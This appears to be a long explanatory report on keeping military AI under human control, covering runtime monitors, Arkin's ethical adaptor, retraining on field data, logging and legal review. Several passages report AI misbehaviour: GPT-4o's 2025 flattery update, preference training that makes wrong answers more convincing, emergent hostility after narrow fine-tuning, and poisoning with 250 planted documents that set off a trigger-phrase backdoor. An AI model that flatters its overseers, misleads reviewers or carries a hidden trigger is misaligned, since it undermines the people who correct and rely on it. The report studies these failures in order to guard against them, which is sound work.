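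Concrete blocks that force drivers to weave would help much more. If they kept every car to 5 metres a second, the first 90 metres would take 18 seconds, leaving 9.5 seconds after the full sequence. The guard could use that time to look at the driver's face or switch on a warning light. Installing the blocks is a slow method of control, but the fast methods barely work at this gate without them.

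### Taking over and sharing the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate takeover with an unarmed drone that surveys an area by itself at low altitude. When the operator monitoring the drone sees that it is filming civilians, the operator takes control and decides whether to fly higher to protect the civilians' privacy or continue the close inspection. In another version, the drone's software recognises a morally sensitive situation and alerts the operator. This spares the operator the dull task of watching constantly, but if the software fails to recognise such a situation, the operator may never hear about it.

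An operator can press the takeover button quickly but needs longer to work out where the drone is, what it has seen and what it was about to do. Taking over without knowing this may make matters worse. The soldiers in van Diggelen and colleagues' virtual-reality mission said they felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight. They also found it difficult to tell friend from foe.

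Human takeover tends to fail in the same conditions that make armies want autonomy. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons for using autonomous systems: a radio link too poor for remote control, events too fast for a human operator, and too many machines for the available staff. An army that relies on takeover as its main safeguard therefore needs to decide what the machine will do when nobody can take over.

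Adaptive automation changes how people and machines divide the work as conditions change. The operator can make the change, or software can make it when it detects a heavy workload, for example by counting unanswered alerts. People agree on the possible divisions beforehand. At the gate, the guard might approve every shot when one suspicious car is approaching, but let the gun fire without approval when there are five.

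The drawback is that the gun gets the most freedom when the guard has the least attention to spare for its mistakes. It would be better to hand other work to the software first, such as pointing the cameras, tracking the cars and keeping the log, so that the guard could concentrate on whether to fire. If the gun changed mode whenever the number of cars crossed four, the guard could easily lose track of which mode it was in. Switching to the more autonomous mode at five cars and back at two would make that less likely.

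Workload alone is also a poor reason to let a weapon fire by itself, because the gun does not get better at recognising attackers when the guard is busy. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles. Crews use its autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. A crowded street outside a base meets none of these conditions.

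### Software that checks limits

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a learned system will meet situations nobody anticipated, however carefully it is designed and tested. Run-time checking is meant to cover some of these situations. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Lui Sha in 2001. Engineers have since adapted it for aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

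*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a control system with three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A much simpler controller can halt the machine or perform another safe manoeuvre. A monitor switches control between the two, and engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use.

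The rule has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Suppose a drone must stay out of a restricted area. If it is flying straight at the boundary, the monitor must switch to the simple controller while the drone is still at least this far away:

$$d=v\tau+r+e$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed, $\tau$ is the delay before it begins to turn, $r$ is its turning radius and $e$ is the largest likely error in its position. At 20 metres a second, with a 2-second delay, a 60-metre radius and accurate navigation, the distance is 100 metres. If jamming increases the likely position error to 150 metres, the distance rises to 250 metres. A monitor that still used 100 metres could let the drone cross the boundary while recording that it had stayed outside.

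Most of this work has concerned the safety of the machine itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems mainly checked whether a vehicle would collide, leave the drivable area or manoeuvre unsafely. It tests instead whether a command would still let the vehicle avoid restricted regions and finish its mission with its remaining resources. Military systems need this second kind of check because a drone can fly safely and still go to the wrong building.

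Some mission-level checks would be quite simple. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging any mismatch for a person to review. A check that included websites might have flagged the school in Minab, which had a website, but it would miss a school with no online presence.

The fallback can fail too. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that the two controllers may share sensors, power, processors or communications, so one fault can disable both. If glare blinds the gate gun's only camera, for example, a monitor that uses the same camera will not detect the pedestrian either. The monitor must also detect the danger early enough, and the simple controller must be able to keep the machine safe afterwards.

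For some weapons, it is also unclear what a safe state would be. A surveillance drone can fly home, but the gate gun may have no safe state, because holding fire could let a bomb through.

### Arkin's ethical adaptor

Arkin's ethical governor checks an attack beforehand, and its companion, the ethical adaptor, responds to the attack's effects. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe how the adaptor compares the actual damage with the damage the robot predicted. If the actual damage is worse by more than a set amount, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. They take the name from a psychological model and stress that the robot feels nothing. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin writes that the aim is to make such events less likely to happen again.

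Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When guilt passes a class's threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. At maximum guilt, the adaptor switches off every weapon, leaving the robot able to do only other work, such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor, taking explicit responsibility and accepting an external review. Criticism from operators can also raise guilt.

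Leaving out the operators' criticism and a starting threshold, which the worked example does not use, an attack adds this much guilt:

$$G=a\sum_k\sigma_k\beta_k$$

The $\beta_k$ are amounts of different kinds of harm, the $\sigma_k$ are their weights, and $a$ is a factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. In the example, a simulated drone drops a precision-guided bomb and expects no civilian harm. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the drone detects a badly damaged building. Each death has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance justified have a weight of 50 for each step on a damage scale, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. With $a$ at 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, the total is

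$$0.75\,(2\times1+1\times50+1\times25)=57.75$$

out of a maximum of 100. The adaptor switches off the bombs. The drone attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians, which brings guilt to the maximum and disables the remaining weapons.

The second attack shows the design's main weakness. The adaptor acts only after people have died, and its first correction made the drone use a smaller weapon without fixing whatever had caused the wrong prediction. If the drone had failed to detect people inside the first building, it could make the same mistake at the second. Arkin and colleagues suggest that a review after the mission could add new prohibitions, but they had not built that part.

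The adaptor also needs a reliable count of the damage. Without the ground forces, the drone would have counted only the building and added 18.75 (0.75 × 25) to its guilt. People under rubble are hard to see from the air, so guilt could stay lowest after the attacks that did the most harm. An enemy could also try to disarm the robot with false reports of casualties.

Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, but these values show how much a designer could decide without anyone noticing. One death among friendly forces has infinite weight and disarms the robot immediately. Twenty civilian deaths judged to be justified by the target's importance would add at most 15. On a mission of high importance, $a$ falls to 0.5, so disabling every weapon would take three attacks like the first one instead of two.

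They argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. That seems right for a drone on patrol, but if the adaptor disabled the gate gun, someone would have to be ready to guard the base another way.

### AI that initiates actions

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but not public. According to the report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

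A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical. The law may not settle this either. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

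The Pentagon has also ordered preparations for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, in a memo of 30 September described in National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to field autonomous fires (weapons such as artillery and missiles) faster by the 2028 fiscal year. The command is still a proposal, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it.

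An operator who monitors actions instead of initiating them would no longer approve each one, but could veto it. Suppose one operator supervises 20 systems that each propose an action every ten minutes, for a total of 120 proposals an hour. If each check takes 45 seconds, the operator can properly check only 80 of them. The other 40 must wait if every action needs approval, which slows the operation, but go ahead unchecked if the operator only monitors. An operator inclined to accept the machine's advice may also let through some bad proposals among the 80.

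The other methods would change too. Aborting would matter more, because an action may have started before the operator knows about it. Takeover would be harder for an operator who had not been following that system. Adaptive automation would start from a high level of autonomy, so someone would need a reason to reduce it rather than, as now, a reason to increase it. With no person approving each action, run-time checks would often be the only way to stop a bad action before it began, and a missing limit would do more damage. The ethical adaptor would work as before, but it would handle more of the mistakes, after the harm was done.

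For some tasks, monitoring is still better than requiring a person to approve each action. A ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a volley of fast missiles, and letting software turn a camera without approval does little harm. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. They could begin by listing the actions AI may initiate and stating, for each one, whether the system should proceed or stop if the person monitoring it does not respond.

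## Retraining a system on corrections and outcomes

A guard who stops the gate gun from firing at a van full of floor tiles saves the driver, but the classifier will raise the same alarm at the next such van. To prevent that, engineers have to retrain the model on a record of its mistakes. Armed forces often struggle to compile that record because they do not find out what happened after a system acted.

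### Correcting labels

The simplest kind of retraining starts with a corrected label. For example, a classifier marks a van as hostile, but a soldier searches it and finds only tiles. Someone labels the images of the van "harmless" and adds them to the training set. Engineers retrain the model, test the new version on vehicles it has not seen, and install it if it does better than the old one.

Adding one corrected image of the van to 50,000 training images has little effect. Engineers can give it more weight, but the classifier might then learn that a low rear axle always means a vehicle is harmless, and miss a real car bomb. The label also doesn't show why the classifier was wrong, so the classifier may get this van right by learning the tile firm's logo. To teach it to rely less on the axle, engineers need images of many harmless vehicles carrying heavy loads, along with images of real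 car bombs for contrast.

This takes a lot of labour. Schraagen (2024) notes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that people usually have to mark where each object is in an image and what it is, which is often too much work to be feasible.

Ukraine is the clearest public example of an armed force updating its models from field data. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine has collected millions of labelled frames over tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine already uses these frames to train the networks that detect targets in Delta, its battle-management system. In March 2026 the ministry opened its archive to Ukrainian and allied companies, which can train models on the videos but cannot take them away. According to DroneXL (2026), the archive includes targets taking evasive action.

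Ukrainian firms also keep their models small so that they can retrain them quickly as conditions change, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, explains in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that drones at the front now use models trained on this data to identify and track targets.

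The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022, and that this much video would make an AI "something supernatural". But the amount of footage doesn't show how much retraining has reduced errors. An annotator can usually recognise a tank from the picture, so the footage should be good for teaching a model to find tanks. It is much less useful for teaching a model to tell whether the people in an ordinary car are soldiers, because a drone that explodes on impact sends back no pictures of the result, and a second drone may film only a burning car.

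### Learning from comparisons

Many outputs have no single correct label. If an assistant summarises surveillance footage, reviewers may struggle to write the ideal summary or score one out of ten, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 how to train systems on such comparisons, and language model developers now use the method widely.

Suppose the assistant writes two summaries. Summary $a$ states that a van stopped outside a school for four minutes and that the camera could not see who got out. Summary $b$ calls the van probable enemy reconnaissance. A second model, the reward model, gives each summary a score, $r$, and the scores imply a probability that a reviewer will prefer $a$:

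$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}}$$

If the reward model starts with $r(a)=1$ and $r(b)=2$, the predicted probability that the reviewer prefers $a$ is $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. The reviewer prefers $a$, because $b$ includes claims that the footage doesn't support. Training raises $r(a)$ and lowers $r(b)$ in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other choice, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by about 0.37, so $r(a)$ rises to 1.37, $r(b)$ falls to 1.63, and the probability rises to 43%. In practice, training changes the reward model's parameters instead of the two scores directly, so the scores of similar summaries change too. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score summaries that no reviewer has seen.

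Engineers then have the assistant write new summaries and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because an assistant that chases the score without limit will find text that the reward model overrates. If training works perfectly, the odds of writing $a$ rather than $b$ become

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

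where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original assistant wrote the cautious summary 20% of the time when choosing between the two, and the finished reward model scores it 2 points higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the assistant writes the cautious summary 65% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 93%.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. When a reviewer compares two unlawful strike plans, the system therefore learns which one is preferable but not that both are unacceptable. Reviewers need some way to reject both, and engineers have to train the system on those rejections separately.

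### Why military outcomes are hard to learn from

Engineers at a shopping website can see within minutes whether a customer bought what the site recommended. Serious events at the gate are too rare to provide such frequent feedback. With 1,000 vehicles a day, the classifier in the earlier example of rare attacks would miss about two attacks a year and raise about 3,650 false alarms. Retraining it on a year of these errors would mostly train it to raise fewer alarms, because only about two of the thousands of examples would be missed attacks.

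The attackers would also change their methods. A correction about saloon cars helps much less if the next bomb arrives on a motorcycle. If attackers adapt every three weeks but retraining and testing take four, each new version will be out of date when it is deployed at the gate.

Records also exist mostly for actions that people took. A strike leaves at least something to investigate, but when analysts drop a name from a target list, usually nobody checks whether the person was a fighter. A model trained only on strikes learns about the cases that people found convincing and gets little information about the ones they wrongly dismissed.

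Even a good record of actions can omit what explains the results. Sewall and Lewis (2010), in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, studied four months of incidents in Afghanistan in which foreign forces had harmed civilians. These incidents were about three times as likely when foreign forces operated alone as when they worked with Afghan forces. Afghan partners may well have prevented mistakes, for example by understanding behaviour that foreigners found suspicious. But units may also have taken partners on easier missions, and the database did not record mission difficulty. A model trained on that database could predict that adding an Afghan soldier to a patrol would make any operation safer.

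### Eight mistakes in eighty strikes

The most damaging gap is a mistake that nobody records. In an invented case, a force carries out 80 strikes on the advice of a targeting system, and 8 of them hit the wrong people. The force assesses the results from the air, and this remote assessment records one mistake in five. On average, the log contains 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 mistakes, so the logged error rate is

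$$\frac{1.6}{80}=2\%$$

The true rate is 10%. If each mistake has an independent one-in-five chance of entering the log, there is a 17% chance that the log will contain no mistakes.

Retraining on this log would do more harm than leaving it unused. On average, 6.4 of the 8 mistakes would enter the training set as successful strikes, teaching the model that people like those victims are good targets. If engineers then tested the retrained model against the same kind of log, they would count similar mistakes as correct.

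The log can also make an improvement look like a failure. Suppose the force cuts its true error rate from 10% to 5% and starts visiting strike sites, which raises the share of mistakes it records from a fifth to half. The logged rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, so judging commanders on it would discourage them from inspecting the sites.

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of strikes on the ground, including those that nobody has complained about. But a random 20 of the 80 strikes would include none of the mistaken ones about 9% of the time. If the sample included two mistaken strikes, the result would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The force would learn from such a sample that its log was unreliable, but would get very few examples for retraining.

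### What investigators found on the ground

Published comparisons suggest that it is not too pessimistic to assume only one mistake in five is recorded. According to The Intercept (2020), an unpublished Defense Department study found that initial assessments from the air missed civilian casualties in 90% of the Afghan cases it analysed, and ground forces found those casualties later. If remote assessment missed 90% of the mistakes in the invented case, the logged error rate would be 1%. But the 90% figure is second-hand, and it concerns first assessments, which the military may later correct. It also measures civilian casualties, which can happen even when a strike hits the right target.

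In 2017 reporters for The New York Times Magazine visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition airstrikes in Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians* reports that this was 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. The reporters worked in a few areas, while the coalition's rate covered the whole country. Location may therefore explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a 31-fold difference.

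In Raqqa, Syria, Amnesty International's researchers repeatedly visited strike sites and found far more civilian deaths than the Pentagon had acknowledged. The World, a US radio programme, reported the discrepancy in *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019). The Pentagon told the programme that its reviews used strike video, mission reports and intelligence.

Consistent Life Network's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that only one of 1,311 US military assessments of possible civilian casualties included a visit to the site, and only two included interviews with people who had been there. The unit that carried out a strike often also investigated it. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, a figure The New York Times considers far too low.

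Watching a target for longer may not solve the problem. According to a Pentagon account, US forces observed a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike in August 2021, and a general later told reporters that they had reached "reasonable certainty" that it was a threat. The strike killed ten civilians. The Intercept (2021) recounts that journalists at the scene quickly contradicted the official version. If they had not gone there, the strike might have been labelled in a training set as the successful destruction of a car bomb.

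Ground investigators make mistakes too, because witnesses may have reasons to lie, families may have moved the bodies, and fighters often wear ordinary clothes. But investigators can speak to relatives and look under rubble, which an aircraft can't do.

Better records of civilian casualties can help armed forces reduce them. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, reports that reliable figures for Afghanistan became available only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. Analysts then used them to identify causes, mainly the misidentification of civilians as enemies, and commanders changed their guidance and training. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission or to the safety of friendly forces. These changes involved training people rather than software, but retraining a model would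 require the same kind of records.

### Approvals that nobody checked

Operators' approvals and rejections can be misleading training data, though engineers will be tempted to use them because operators produce them all day. In the earlier hypothetical, with explanations on the screen, the officer accepted 76 of 80 correct recommendations and 16 of 20 wrong ones. Of the 92 approvals, 16 would enter the training set as false confirmations, and 4 of the 8 rejections would label correct advice as wrong.

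If retraining worked perfectly, the system would learn to give the officer's answer every time. Its agreement with the officer would rise from 92% to 100%, which could look like a success in a progress report. But its accuracy would still be 80%, because the officer was right only 80% of the time. Engineers should therefore train only on decisions that someone has checked against independent evidence, and keep the rest as a record of what operators did.

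Training a language model on human preferences can make its mistakes harder to catch. In a paper presented in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. Preference training made the model more convincing but no more accurate, and people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. A staff officer reviewing summaries between meetings may have less time than Wen's participants did.

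Reviewers can also reward a system for pleasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then began withdrawing it within days. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. An assistant in a military headquarters could similarly learn to find support for the commander's preferred plan. Reviewers who don't know which plan the commander favours would be less likely to reward this.

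### Forgetting and poisoning

Retraining can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. If engineers update the gate classifier on winter images alone, it may get worse at recognising cars in summer dust, because errors on summer images don't affect the training. Engineers usually guard against this by mixing old examples with the new ones. The training method also affects how much is lost. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, compared models that had learned a new task equally well. Those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, lost fewer earlier abilities than those trained to copy correct answers. Models lost more when their behaviour on the new task had moved further from the original model's.

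An enemy can corrupt the data as well. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a language model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text. A large training set is therefore not protection in itself, though the result does not show that a fault harder to notice than gibberish would be as easy to plant.

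An attacker could mislead the classifier at the gate without falsifying any labels. For several months, the attacker could send harmless vans with a yellow sticker quickly through the zone. Guards would search them, find nothing and correctly label them harmless. After a few updates, the classifier might treat the sticker as a sign of safety, and the attacker could put one on a van carrying a bomb. Ukraine's rule that companies cannot remove its videos makes them harder to steal, but does not stop an enemy from staging what the cameras record. Engineers can look for features that have suddenly become influential, and test how the classifier responds when they digitally add the sticker to images of known attackers.

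### Testing again after an update

An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse at something important. Suppose the old classifier caught 190 of 200 recorded attacks and the new one catches 192. The new version might catch eight attacks that the old one missed but miss six that the old one caught, and all six might involve motorcycles. Engineers would discover this only by comparing the two versions case by case.

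| What to test again | Why the earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Old cases, including rare attacks and protected vehicles | The model may have forgotten them |
| Recent cases with independently verified labels | Conditions and enemy tactics have changed |
| Confidence figures and firing thresholds | A score of 0.95 may now mean a different chance of being right |
| Explanations and probes | The new version may use different cues or represent them differently |
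| Hard limits, refusals and fallback modes | Changed outputs may reach them in new ways |
| Operators working with the system | They learned when to distrust the old version |

Engineers who retrain a system can easily overlook its operators. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that updating an AI to be more accurate could make it and its user perform worse together, because the new version failed in cases where the user had learned to trust the old one. Engineers therefore need to tell operators how the system's mistakes have changed and give them practice with the new version.

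Language models need especially broad tests, because a narrow update can change unrelated behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An army that updated an assistant to write better logistics reports would have reason to retest the assistant's answers about targets.

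Repeating every test after each update is expensive. Even a basic reliability test takes hundreds of vehicles, and a system updated weekly would need a new run every week. Engineers can reduce the work by running the new version on live video without letting it control anything, then having people examine the cases where it disagrees with the old version. This comparison misses errors that both versions make. Engineers also need to hold back some test cases from development, because repeatedly choosing the version that does best on the same cases gradually fits the model to them.

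Delaying an update is also risky, since the old version may be failing against a new enemy tactic while the tests run. It is reasonable to release an update sooner if the software only points out vehicles for a pilot to inspect than if it decides when a gun fires. In either case, the unit should keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

### Learning during a mission

Military engineers usually avoid letting a weapon's model retrain itself during a mission, because the version that acts would then differ from the one they tested. Two guns that started with the same model but guarded different gates could behave differently within a week, and the commander who authorised them would have approved neither version. Investigators would also need a record of every change to work out which version was running when a gun fired.

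The data would also be worst during a mission, because examples would be few, most outcomes would be unknown, and the enemy could shape what the system learned within hours. If the gun fired at a harmless car and nobody corrected the record, the system could count the shot as a success and become more likely to fire at the next harmless car.

Some adjustment during a mission is still sensible. A camera can adapt to fading light, and tracking software can update its picture of a vehicle as the vehicle turns, provided engineers have tested the full range of adjustment. Arkin's ethical adaptor also changes a robot's behaviour during a mission, but by default it only disables weapons. If broader changes are needed, the unit can record the new cases, tighten limits by hand or switch the system off, and wait to retrain it until someone has checked the labels.

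## Legal review, records and monitoring by defence organisations

Before the gate gun goes into service, someone outside the engineering team has to decide whether the army may lawfully use it, and under what conditions. Each time engineers retrain the classifier, someone has to decide whether that permission still covers the new version. If the gun kills an innocent driver, investigators need records of what it did. Armed forces have long had procedures for these tasks, but they designed them for weapons whose behaviour doesn't change from year to year.

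### What a legal review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. The Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish their results, and only a minority of states have said publicly that they review weapons regularly.

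A military lawyer usually carries out the legal review, with advice from engineers and doctors. The lawyer checks whether a treaty bans that type of weapon outright, as with blinding lasers, and whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or severe, lasting damage to the environment. The lawyer also checks whether users can aim the weapon at a particular military target and limit its effects. The review covers the weapon's expected use, so a commander can still use an approved weapon unlawfully.

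The gate gun's barrel and bullets would easily pass legal review, but it is harder to establish whether users can direct the gun at attackers. With a rifle, the lawyer mostly needs to know that it shoots straight, because the soldier holding it tells fighters from civilians. When the gate gun fires automatically, that distinction depends partly on its classifier, so the lawyer has to know how often the classifier is wrong and what the traffic is like. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about one false alarm a month at a remote checkpoint with three vehicles a day, but ten a day at the gate, where 1,000 vehicles pass daily.

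A lawyer can deal with this by approving the gun only under certain conditions, for example that it fires automatically only while barriers keep ordinary traffic out of the target zone. But no treaty gives an acceptable error rate, so the lawyer has to choose one and may be tempted to adopt whatever figure the engineers achieved.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software such as Lavender, which does not itself fire weapons, is a "means or method of warfare" and so needs a legal review. There is a good case for reviewing a program that ranks people for possible attack, because it can affect who dies far more than a new rifle does. That argument doesn't extend to all software used in a headquarters, but armies could reasonably review any software that officers routinely rely on when they choose targets. Even then, an army might buy a language model to summarise reports and find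 a year later that officers were asking it to rank targets, although nobody had decided to acquire a targeting system.

### When the software changes after approval

Armies normally review a weapon again when they modify it significantly. A new warhead is an obvious change. A retrained classifier is harder to notice because it runs in the same gun under the same name, and it may classify only a few kinds of vehicle differently.

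Suppose the army requires a new legal review whenever an update raises the false-alarm rate by more than half a percentage point. Ten updates then each raise it by 0.4 points. The rate goes from 1% to 5%, and false alarms at the gate go from 10 a day to 50, but no single update requires a review. The army can avoid this by comparing each update with the version that the lawyer last reviewed, instead of with the previous update. The second update would then bring the total increase to 0.8 points and require a new review.

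If engineers retrain the classifier every few weeks, lawyers can't repeat the whole review each time. They could approve a range of changes in advance. Engineers could then retrain on new images as long as the model passes an agreed set of tests, while a new type of target, a new location or a new firing mode would need further legal review. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical AI plan updates this way. This is harder for weapons, because an enemy who changes tactics can make the agreed tests out of date.

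The approval can also lapse without any change to the software. If a market opens beside the gate, the gun is working in conditions the lawyer never considered. The approval therefore has to state conditions that can be measured at the base, such as the number of pedestrians per hour, and name the person who will measure them.

### Records that can reconstruct a shot

To find out why the gun fired at a particular car, investigators need records from before, during and after the shot.

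| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, software and settings | Whether this was the version that the lawyer reviewed |
| Raw camera images | What was in front of the gun, whatever the classifier called it |
| The classifier's outputs, with times | What it detected and how confident it was |
| A copy of the guard's screen | What the guard could have known |
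| The firing mode and the guard's actions | Who or what started the shot, and how long the guard had |
| Orders in force and the target zone | What the commander had authorised |
| Findings from the site | Who was in the car |

Engineers could easily forget to save a copy of what the screen showed. For example, the software might give a 40% probability that a pedestrian was in the line of fire, when its designers had set the screen to show pedestrians only above 50%. An investigator who saw only a log of the software's outputs might think the guard had ignored a warning, but the copy of the screen would show that no warning had appeared.

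Engineers can rerun the case with the stored images and model version, then change one thing at a time, for instance by editing the image to raise the rear axle. If the output differs from the original before they change anything, some record is missing. Language models are harder to rerun because their answers vary, so the record has to include the full prompt, any retrieved documents, and the settings that control randomness. An army that rents a model also needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions, or the version that gave the advice may no longer exist.

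The base should also record what happens when the gun does not fire. If it keeps only the alarms, it will have no images of the attacks that the classifier missed. Recording everything is easy at a fixed site. A good camera might produce 2.5 megabytes a second, so filming 1,000 vehicles a day for ten seconds each would produce 25 gigabytes a day, or about nine terabytes a year. It is much harder for a small drone that explodes on its target, because only the data it transmits before impact will survive.

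Someone who fears blame may want to alter the log. Engineers can make this detectable by giving each record a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the record before it:

$$h_n=H(r_n\,\Vert\,h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the new record, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $\Vert$ joins them together, and $H$ is a function that turns any data into a fingerprint. Changing one old record changes every later fingerprint. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so another organisation has to hold a copy of the latest one. Even then, the fingerprints can reveal only changes made after the software wrote the records, not errors in the original records, such as a classifier labelling a family car "hostile".

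Investigators also need documents from before the gun arrived that show where the training images came from, which tests the model failed, what conditions the lawyer set, and who accepted the remaining risks. Meaningful human control requires that the outcome can be traced to a responsible person, and nobody can do that without a record of who accepted those risks.

Auditors can randomly sample decisions to hold fire as well as strikes, and compare the logs with evidence from outside the system, such as findings from site visits.

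### Who may read the records

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. An enemy who read the gate gun's log could work out which vehicles it fails to flag, and images from a surveillance aircraft can reveal how good its cameras are. Secrecy also protects people from embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which of these reasons explains why a record is secret. The Pentagon has published neither its April 2026 targeting doctrine nor its findings on the Minab school strike.

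A supplier may refuse to reveal its training data or model parameters because competitors could copy them. Verdiesen's method of checking a system from outside doesn't require this information, but it often can't show why the system made a mistake. An army can learn more by securing access to the model in the contract, before it depends on the product. It could require the supplier to let cleared investigators rerun the model after an incident, or to deposit a copy with a third party that releases it only for an investigation.

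Officials have to learn which contract terms work when buying AI, and the US system for learning this is weak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases, such as which terms on data rights and testing were useful. Pentagon policy does not require this.

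Different people need different records. An investigator with a security clearance may need everything, including the classifier's thresholds. A legislator needs error rates, the number of incidents and the conditions of the legal approval. The driver's family needs to know whether the army accepts that he was harmless, what went wrong and who is answerable, and none of this would help an enemy much. Some armed forces treat the whole file as being as sensitive as its most secret page. Writing a short, releasable account of each incident would make this practice harder to justify, although the army would still decide what the account included.

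### What binds and what only advises

Officials often cite laws, directives and principles together, as if they all had the same force.

| Document | Whom it applies to | What can happen if people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | States that have ratified the Protocol | The state breaks international law, though no body routinely checks |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Pentagon staff | Superiors can discipline staff or block the weapon |
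| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets (2021) | Pentagon offices | Nothing specific |
| NATO's principles (2021) | Governments of member states | Criticism from allies |
| UK's JSP 936 (2024) | Defence ministry staff, and suppliers through their contracts | The ministry can withhold approval |

Directive 3000.09 is the most demanding of the American documents. It requires realistic testing and a legal review. For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also approve the project before formal development and again before fielding. If a system's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval in an urgent case but not the legal review. The directive binds people inside the Pentagon and gives outsiders no right to enforce it. The Pentagon can rewrite it, although Congress requires notice of any change.

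The directive also exempts some weapons from the senior approval, including those that engage materiel (equipment rather than people) under an operator's supervision to defend a staffed base against sudden attacks. The drafters were probably thinking of missiles and drones. The gate gun's target is a car, which is also equipment but always has a driver in it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the project needs approval from the three senior officials.

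The responsible AI tenets apply to far more systems but require much less. A 2021 memo set out six: governance, warfighter trust, a careful process for developing and buying AI, requirements that take account of responsible use, cooperation with allies and others, and a trained workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's latest review, told NPR that the document was "a memo" and "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

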